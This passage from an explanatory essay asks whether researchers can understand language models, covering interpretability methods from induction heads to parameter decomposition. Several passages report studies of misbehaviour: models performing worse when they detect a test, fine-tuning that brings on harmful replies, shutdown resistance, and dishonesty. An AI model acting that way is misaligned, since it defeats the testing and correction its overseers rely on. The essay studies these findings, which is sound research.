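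Even if no single weight has a meaning, combinations of weights might. Faster computers can search more of these combinations, but that won't help if the combinations don't correspond to anything people can grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard it as an unproven assumption that they do. They compare a model to a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Sometimes there is a reason, such as a tree that gives shade, but often the choice results from many small influences, and even a complete list of them might not amount to a reason.

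It is also hard to find out what a part does by removing it. Quanta Magazine reports that models can contain several independent groups of components that do the same thing, and that when researchers switch off one part, others sometimes perform its function. A part can therefore seem unimportant in an experiment even though the model normally relies on it.

Not everyone accepts that single units are so hard to read. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, re-examined a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than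 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

### The comparison with a gas

Physicists describe systems with far more parts than any language model. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, which is nine billion times the number of parameters in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody follows each molecule, but the ideal gas law,

$$pV = NkT,$$

gives the pressure $p$ quite accurately from the volume $V$, the number of molecules $N$, the temperature $T$ and a constant $k$. No single molecule has a pressure or a temperature, so this is also a case where the parts lack the properties that matter and the whole still has a short description.

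Lillicrap and Kording reply that the gas law works because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Swapping two of a model's weights usually changes what it computes, because training adjusted each of them separately. They were writing about brains and about networks that recognise images or play Go, but this difference applies to language models too. They accept that a simplified description could help predict something like eye movements, but doubt that one could do everything a brain does in a world that cannot be described briefly.

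Language models do follow some laws like those that describe gases. Hinton told StarTalk that for several years, developers could predict how much a network would improve if they made it larger and gave it more data. But such a law describes average performance, just as gas pressure is an average over many collisions. Developers can't use it to predict whether the model will comply with a particular harmful request.

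### What to study instead

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns and work down, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers run a model on contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that differs between the two kinds. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see how the model's answers change. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used the method to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They add that a model often behaves much the same after researchers delete entire layers, and take this as a sign that the overall organisation matters more than the individual parts.

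Other researchers test behaviour directly, much as psychologists study people. This works on a model of any size, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Hinton warns that a model may perform worse than it could when it detects a test. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the cars that detected emissions tests. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but is not reliable.

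Lillicrap and Kording would rather study the training objective, the learning rule and the architecture, which fit into a few pages of code and help people build new networks. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. They also advise governments to write rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

Amodei agrees with much of this diagnosis but is more optimistic. He wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, and called the goal an "MRI for AI". Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the analogy supports their approach, because an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active during a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

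## The view that the learned algorithm can be recovered from the weights

A third group of researchers, most of them in mechanistic interpretability, agrees that knowing a model's operations isn't enough to understand it, but thinks its trained weights contain procedures that people can find and read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to turn a compiled program's machine instructions back into source code that a person can follow.

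The algorithm a language model learns never had any source code, so people who hold this view have to show that the weights contain an algorithm and that their account of it is correct as well as plausible.

### An explanation inside the model

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Models often succeed on inputs that were not in their training data, which is possible only if training has captured regularities in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that such a model must have an internal structure that reflects those regularities. The steps from input to output then explain the model's answer, whether or not anyone has identified them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this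 won't hold everywhere, since a model may also have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

On this view, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. If a model adds 48 and 27 by carrying digits, someone who thinks it looks up the answer in a stored table can predict the output correctly while misunderstanding how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. This matters in practice because two procedures that give the same output on every input tested so far may give different outputs on the next one.

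A model could have plenty of structure and still use concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts won't prevent people from understanding these models. According to the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. According to the weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability will fail if the weak form is false, and they invite others to prove or refute it. They offer no arguments that either form is true. If a model's choice of words results from many small influences that don't amount to a reason, as the driver's choice of parking space does in Hendrycks and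 Hiscott's example, even the weak form may be false.

### Methods from biology

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that only serious attempts to divide a network into understandable parts can show how far this is possible. They recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a function into smaller ones, finding the part that performs each, and testing the result with experiments. They argue that tools for explaining single decisions, such as those that highlight the most influential part of an image, don't together explain the whole system.

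Their main example is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues generated images that made particular neurons respond as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families, and followed the connections backwards from the neurons that responded to curves. They found that neurons in early layers detect small stripes, neurons in later layers combine the stripes into lines, and neurons in even later layers combine the lines into curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

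The researchers used artificial curves to test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, and found that neither colour nor fill made a difference. One of them then followed the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network's responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, since a false description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

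Kästner and Crook defend borrowing methods from neuroscience, even though neuroscientists have studied brains for decades without fully understanding them. They argue that AI researchers can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and build networks that are easier to study, none of which is possible with a brain. They also argue that billions of parameters don't make the task hopeless. The same pattern often recurs many times in a network, as with neurons that detect the same curve at different angles, so researchers don't have to study every parameter separately. They concede that the work takes a lot of time, money and skill.

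### Where to look and what to copy

Image networks like InceptionV1 have no attention, so transformers needed new methods. Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers that had attention but no feed-forward networks. They also left out layer normalisation and constant terms to simplify the algebra.

Their first step was to combine the four matrices of an attention head into two. If we substitute the formulas for the query and the key into the attention score, we get

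$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where the symbol $\top$ means that rows and columns trade places. The head's output becomes

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much weight the head gives each earlier position, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from those positions. Engineers keep the four underlying matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$) separate because this takes far less computation, but the two products are easier to interpret. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can change together in infinitely many ways without changing $W_{QK}$ or the model's behaviour, so we can learn very little from a single entry of $W_Q$.

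To see what the products can do, consider a transformer with no layers at all. It looks up the current token in the embedding table $W_E$ and multiplies the result by the final matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for each possible next token. If $t_i$ is a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, the scores are

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i .$$

In a transformer without layers, the product $W_U W_E$ is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. No information can move between positions, so the best the model can do is approximate how often one token follows another in the training data. It might learn that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". This limit holds whatever the weights are, but the entries in the table depend on training.

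Adding one attention layer gives

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ come from the scores $t_i^\top W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j$, after the usual scaling and softmax. (I have left out the positional encoding.) Each head therefore amounts to two tables whose rows and columns stand for tokens. One shows how strongly the current token draws on each earlier token, and the other shows how much that earlier token raises the score of each possible next token.

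Elhage and colleagues call the resulting patterns skip-trigrams, because they involve three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, a head might raise the score of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. In the trained models they studied, most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of a token that has already appeared. By one measure, 10 of 12 heads did this.

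The two tables also reveal the model's mistakes. A head's effect is the product of one number that depends on "keep" and "in" and another that depends on "keep" and "mind", so a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights, which would be hard to explain from the outputs alone.

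Elhage and colleagues write that no "algorithmic mystery" remains in a one-layer model of this kind. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many for a person to keep in mind. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a large database and what it means to query it. Guest and colleagues draw a similar comparison for neural networks in general.

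### Induction heads

In a transformer with two layers, heads in the second layer can use information that heads in the first have moved. The two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined did this mainly to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. They call the second-layer heads responsible induction heads. Suppose the text is "Tom Reed met Ann. Tom", and that each word and the full stop is one token. A good guess for the next token is "Reed", which followed "Tom" the first time. The model arrives at it as follows:

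1. A head in the first layer gives most of its weight to the previous token. At position 2, it copies information about "Tom" into the vector for "Reed", which now contains information about both tokens.
2. An induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, the second "Tom", at position 6. It computes the key at position 2 from the information that the first head copied there, which is also about "Tom". The two match, so position 2 gets a high score.
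3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies the token at position 2 and raises the score of "Reed".

If position 2 scores 6 and the other five positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^6/(e^6+5)$, or about 0.99. The match comes from a term in the second layer's attention score that multiplies matrices from both layers:

$$t_i^\top W_E^\top\, W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, W_E\; t_{j-1} .$$

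This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. A one-layer model has no such term. Its key at position 2 depends only on "Reed", so it would copy "Reed" after "Tom" only if the training data had made that pair likely. An induction head can copy "Reed" even if the model has never seen the two names together.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model random tokens in a sequence that repeated three times. The usual statistics of language were no help here, but the induction heads still gave high weight to the tokens that would come next. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrices that compare tokens should favour identical ones, and the output-value matrices should raise the score of whichever token they copy. A summary measure of both properties put all the induction heads at the extreme end of the scale. (A software bug affected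 the original diagram of how the two layers interact, and they later published a corrected figure.)

Elhage and colleagues report that large language models also form many induction heads, in the same basic way. But their analysis left out the feed-forward networks, which contain two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. They had made much less progress with those networks.

### Addition on a circle

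One of the clearest successes with a feed-forward network came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer had learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 plus 20 gives 7, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. They trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got the rest right too, so it had not just memorised the answers.

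The procedure they found treats each number as an angle. For some whole number $k$, let $\omega = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores the sine and cosine of $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, and the model then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

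The final matrix uses these to give every possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c .$$

The score is highest when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is when $c$ is the right answer. A single value of $k$ doesn't separate the answers well. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998. The model adds up the scores for several values of $k$, and wrong answers that score close to 1 for one value usually score much lower for another.

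Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The embedding table consisted mostly of waves at a handful of frequencies, and the final matrix used the same ones. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the model's calculations, it stopped giving the right answers, but removing the others did no harm. The account also helped explain why the model, which had memorised its examples early in training, suddenly began to get new pairs right much later. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric procedure had been growing in the weights well before the model's answers to new pairs improved.

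Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as evidence that some networks learn genuine algorithms. Modular addition is an unusually easy case, because people already understand it and a computer can check all 12,769 inputs. Even here, the architecture and the task don't determine which algorithm a model will learn. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that similar small networks sometimes add differently, depending on details of their design and training.

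### Training models to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a transformer's weights easier to interpret. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, it is harder for a model to spread one concept over many units.

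They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing accuracy, replacing the activity of each removed part with its average. The parts that remained were together about one-sixteenth the size of those that remained in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only those parts badly damaged performance on the task.

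One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, which the model does with a circuit of just nine connections. In the first feed-forward network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

The researchers also studied how a model determines whether to end a list with one square bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and that an extra opening bracket in a comment would make it close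 a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct, and the error with long lists appeared in the complete model as well as in the circuit. I find this more persuasive than the small size of the circuits, because knowing the weights allowed the researchers to predict correctly how the model would handle new kinds of input.

Gao and colleagues explained by hand only circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

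A sparse model might also work differently from an ordinary one. To find out, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model and learned to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

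### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders and similar methods to split activations instead, but Goodfire, the company behind much of the recent work on weights, argues that reading activations doesn't explain the computations that produced them.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of three closely related methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) followed with a version that needs less compute. All three methods look for parts that add up to the original weights. The parts should be as simple as possible, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input.

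The most recent version is from April 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top .$$

Given an input vector $x$, each part computes $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output, so it responds to one direction in the input and contributes one direction to the output. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition, where more features are stored than there are dimensions. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, can't handle superposition.

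For each input, a second network estimates how important each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. No combination of these multipliers should change the model's output much. During training, the method searches for the combinations that change the output most and adjusts the parts to reduce that change.

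This strict test rules out a trivial solution, in which a method creates a separate part for every training text and each part reproduces the right output when all the others are off. These parts would be only a list of texts and outputs, and would explain nothing about the model. They would fail the test as soon as some of the other parts were on.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding table. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many had recognisable roles, including one that responded to words such as "and", "or" and "but". With all the parts switched on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the parts needed for each token, it did about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the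 rest of the weights still mattered.

The results complicate the analysis of attention heads one at a time. The model had a head that mostly attended to the previous token, as in the first step of induction. But a single pair of parts, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produced this behaviour across several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues also examined how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". They found a set of 14 parts that gave the right answer when all the others were off, but failed completely when the search could switch other parts partly back on. In their blog post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they argue that this casts doubt on many of the circuits other researchers have found with weaker tests.

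Their own decomposition doesn't fully pass the test either. When they ran the search for damaging combinations for 320 steps instead of 20, it found some that changed the output drastically. They add that total resistance may not be desirable, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in parts the model hardly uses. They don't yet know how much resistance is enough.

They also tried a practical use, changing a single part to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better and with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose a favourable example. They have mapped which parts influence which others, but not exactly how the parts combine, so they consider their explanations incomplete.

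In the blog post, the team calls the method "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 42,000 times as many parameters as the model they took apart, and their paper lists greater efficiency among the things still needed for larger models. A reader of the post pointed out that the method favours parts the model rarely uses, and worried that the circuits behind a model's deception might be active most of the time. One of the researchers replied that the method had already found parts that are active on nearly every token, such as those that attend to the previous token, and that it would work poorly only if many circuits in the same layer were always active together.

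### Full understanding or useful parts

Researchers who study models' internal workings disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. The more ambitious want to reverse-engineer all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, hope to combine explanations of single outputs into explanations of whole tasks, and eventually of the entire model. One reason for aiming this high is that a partial explanation may not hold for inputs unlike those studied. Another is that methods that skip some of the computation can mislead. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found this way may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose.

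In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards a more pragmatic approach. It would start from specific safety problems, try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks with clear results. The change is notable because Nanda had worked on both induction heads and modular addition.

Kästner and Crook argue on philosophical grounds that a fairly abstract description of a model is enough for some purposes, and that people can benefit without explaining every parameter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right level of detail depends on the goal. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting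 a neural network at a given scale of precision."

Gao and colleagues see a use for both approaches. They want to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the circuits they find also occur in larger, ordinary models. They also suggest training sparse models to imitate a leading model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take much less work than explaining everything. They admit that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the more ambitious approach. The Alignment Research Center avoids this problem by trying to estimate a model's performance from its weights without requiring a person to understand the explanation.

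The ambitious programme can succeed only if something close to the strong form of Explanatory Optimism is true. The pragmatic programme can succeed even if people never understand most of a model, as long as they understand the parts that matter for the decision they face. But researchers have to know which parts those are, and a dangerous behaviour nobody has thought to look for may depend on parts nobody has studied.

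## Does understanding every operation amount to understanding the model?

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much can depend on the weights. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It adds them to get $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then computes

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1).$$

ReLU is the function from the original transformer that replaces every negative number with zero, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights.

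| Inputs | Output | $a=1,\ b=-2$ (XOR) | $a=0,\ b=1$ (AND) | $a=1,\ b=-1$ (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | $2a+b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the weights 1 and −2, the network computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Other weights make it compute AND (both inputs are 1) or OR (at least one is). The operations and their order stay the same, so someone who knew only the operations couldn't say what the network outputs for two 1s.

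That person would still know that, whatever the weights are, two 0s give 0 and swapping the inputs makes no difference. Of the 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible inputs, only four meet both conditions: XOR, AND, OR and the function that is always 0. The architecture rules out the other 12, and the weights determine which of those four the network computes. Theorists have proved similar limits for transformers.

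The example also bears on the question Guest and colleagues ask about logistic regression, which is what changes when there are many units instead of one. A single logistic unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose we count its output as 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c$ is positive. XOR then requires

$$w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0.$$

Adding the two conditions on the left gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and adding the two on the right gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. Two ReLUs together can therefore do something that no single logistic unit can. Across the four inputs, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is correlated with the answer.

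Guest and colleagues could rightly reply that they understand this difference, since the proof uses only the arithmetic. But the proof shows what such networks can do, which doesn't tell us what any particular network does.

### The algorithm in between

Critics of the preprint reply using Marr's levels. They grant that engineers know the task and the arithmetic, but say nobody chose the algorithm that connects them. For example, someone who trains a network on chess games doesn't decide whether it will memorise positions or calculate ahead, or how far. Gyges makes a similar distinction between the recipe for a network and the result of following it. Keller and Eisenmann add that researchers have failed to predict many capabilities of language models from the objective, the training data and the architecture.

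The algorithm matters because it determines what happens on inputs nobody has tried. The network above computes XOR by counting the 1s. Another way is to compare the inputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

This gives the same answers for every combination of 0s and 1s. But if both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Both networks fit a slightly more general architecture, in which each ReLU has its own weight for each input. Someone who knew that architecture, the task and the result of every test with 0s and 1s still couldn't predict the output when both inputs are 0.5.

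Something similar happened with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test from psychology in which a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to work out what the character believes. GPT-3.5 passed tests like this one, but it often failed when the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a detail, for example by making the bag transparent. Perhaps it was matching familiar wording without keeping track of beliefs. Other researchers later found that many such errors went away when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that models had trouble with transparency rather than with beliefs. These are rival hypotheses about the algorithm, and the formulas for attention aren't evidence for either.

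How many functions a network could compute doesn't determine how hard it is to understand. Critics often add that a large enough network can implement any algorithm, and conclude that we don't know which one training has found. The premise is roughly right, since mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, and that transformers which read back their own output can in principle run any program. But the conclusion doesn't follow. A table with a row for every possible input can represent any function of those inputs, and once it is filled in, we can easily read which one it represents. The little network in the example can compute only four functions, yet nobody could say which one without seeing $a$ and $b$.

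The theorems also concern what a network could do with some choice of weights, possibly a network far larger than any real one. Nobody has settled whether training reaches only a small and fairly uninteresting part of what the weights allow, such as rules of thumb about which words go together.

Better support for the conclusion comes from cases where researchers examined a model's computation and were surprised. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer added numbers using trigonometry, which nothing in its architecture had indicated. Gyges reports that larger language models also seem to place whole numbers on a circle or a helix and add them by rotation. If someone asks such a model how it got the answer, its output describes carrying digits in the usual way, so researchers can't rely on its explanation instead of examining its computation.

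Guest and colleagues' best reply is probably that this kind of ignorance is ordinary. A cardiologist can understand hearts without having examined a particular patient's. Science mostly studies kinds of things, whereas a learned algorithm belongs to one particular model. Guest and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that what we don't understand is the data inside the model. They could add that this gap in our knowledge doesn't suggest that the model has a mind. Nobody would call a network mysterious just because we can't tell whether it computes AND or OR until we see its weights.

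This works for questions about neural networks in general. But people who ask whether anyone understands a model usually mean one set of weights, because that is what a hospital or a bank is about to rely on. The unknown part is no less important if we call it data, since we could also call $a$ and $b$ data, and they determine what the network computes.

### A chip that engineers understand completely

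Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a processor as if it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand at every level. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so all 3,510 transistors could be simulated. Jonas and Kording ran the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour of an animal. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, with none of the noise of a real brain.

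They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still produced its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, so it would be wrong to conclude that those needed only for Donkey Kong are specific to that game.

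Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but revealed little about the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other got some connections right and missed others. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. None of these results came close to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an adder.

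Both sides can use this result. Jonas and Kording had access to every wire and every voltage in the chip, and that wasn't enough to understand it, which counts against the idea that knowing all of a system's operations amounts to understanding the system. But a good explanation of the chip already existed, and they didn't find it with their methods, so the failure of similar methods on a language model is weak evidence that no good explanation exists. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, since they had all the data they needed. They suggest that experiments isolating one computation would have helped, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them.

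"We designed and built them" covers less of a neural network than it does of a chip. The designers of the 6502 chose its registers and adders, so they knew how the parts would work together before the chip existed. The builders of a neural network choose only the operations. The architecture is like the chip, and the weights are like a game cartridge. An engineer who knows the 6502 perfectly still has to read or run a cartridge to find out whether it contains Donkey Kong or Pitfall. Unlike a cartridge, the weights have no programmer who wrote them and could explain them.

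### Same operations, different behaviour

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, does to real language models what changing $a$ and $b$ does to the little network. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ measures 5,000 by 5,000, $B$ might measure 5,000 by 32 and $A$ 32 by 5,000. Training then sets only 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Since $W'$ is the same size as $W$, the model can carry out exactly the same operations as before.

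In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour very broadly. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code, and it then sometimes gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues produced it with human-written text by training models on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most upvoted answers had a smaller harmful effect.

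Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such cases. They found 6,575 sets of about 150 examples that read like ordinary training data but cause behaviour a reader wouldn't expect. The sets covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One set consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. The search used one small model, but 72 per cent of the sets also affected all five other models they tried. The effects were often modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

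Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects, and 21 remained after an attention check. They could read every example in a dataset and had to pick one of the eight behaviours. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The participants were right in 63 per cent of trials. Two thirds of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored slightly higher. An AI model from OpenAI got 86 per cent, partly by giving that answer often. The participants presumably knew how a transformer and fine-tuning work, but this knowledge and access to the full training set helped them very little.

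Companies run into the same problem. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The company discovered this only after releasing the model. Some effects may take even longer to appear. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviours, and that the link stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model on one and the other appears too. Two models could therefore behave alike now but respond differently to the same further training.

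### Three things that understanding can mean

Guest and colleagues object that "understanding" isn't a technical term in these debates, but philosophers of science have tried to make it one. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's distinction between the feeling of understanding, the ability to use a theory, and the possession of an adequate explanation. Thompson also quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", so the feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has understood.

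Thompson also points out that an explanation is always of some phenomenon, never of an object or system as such. Asking whether we understand a language model is therefore too vague unless we specify what we want to explain about it. The softmax fully explains why the model's probabilities add up to one, but it doesn't help explain why training on insecure code changed the model's reply to a bored user, because the model had the same softmax before the training. Thompson therefore says that a network is a black box only relative to a goal, since it is transparent to someone who wants to read its parameters but can be opaque to someone who wants something else.

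People who work with language models mostly want to understand the principles by which the models work, predict their behaviour, or intervene to change it. The participants in Ye and colleagues' study understood the principles but could barely predict what the models would do.

Prediction can also run ahead of explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. If $p$ is the share of unsafe answers in the field used for training and $q$ the share in another field, they found that approximately

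$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that answers 50 per cent of medical questions unsafely will answer 31 per cent of repair questions unsafely. If the medical share rises to 84 per cent, the repair share rises to 54 per cent.

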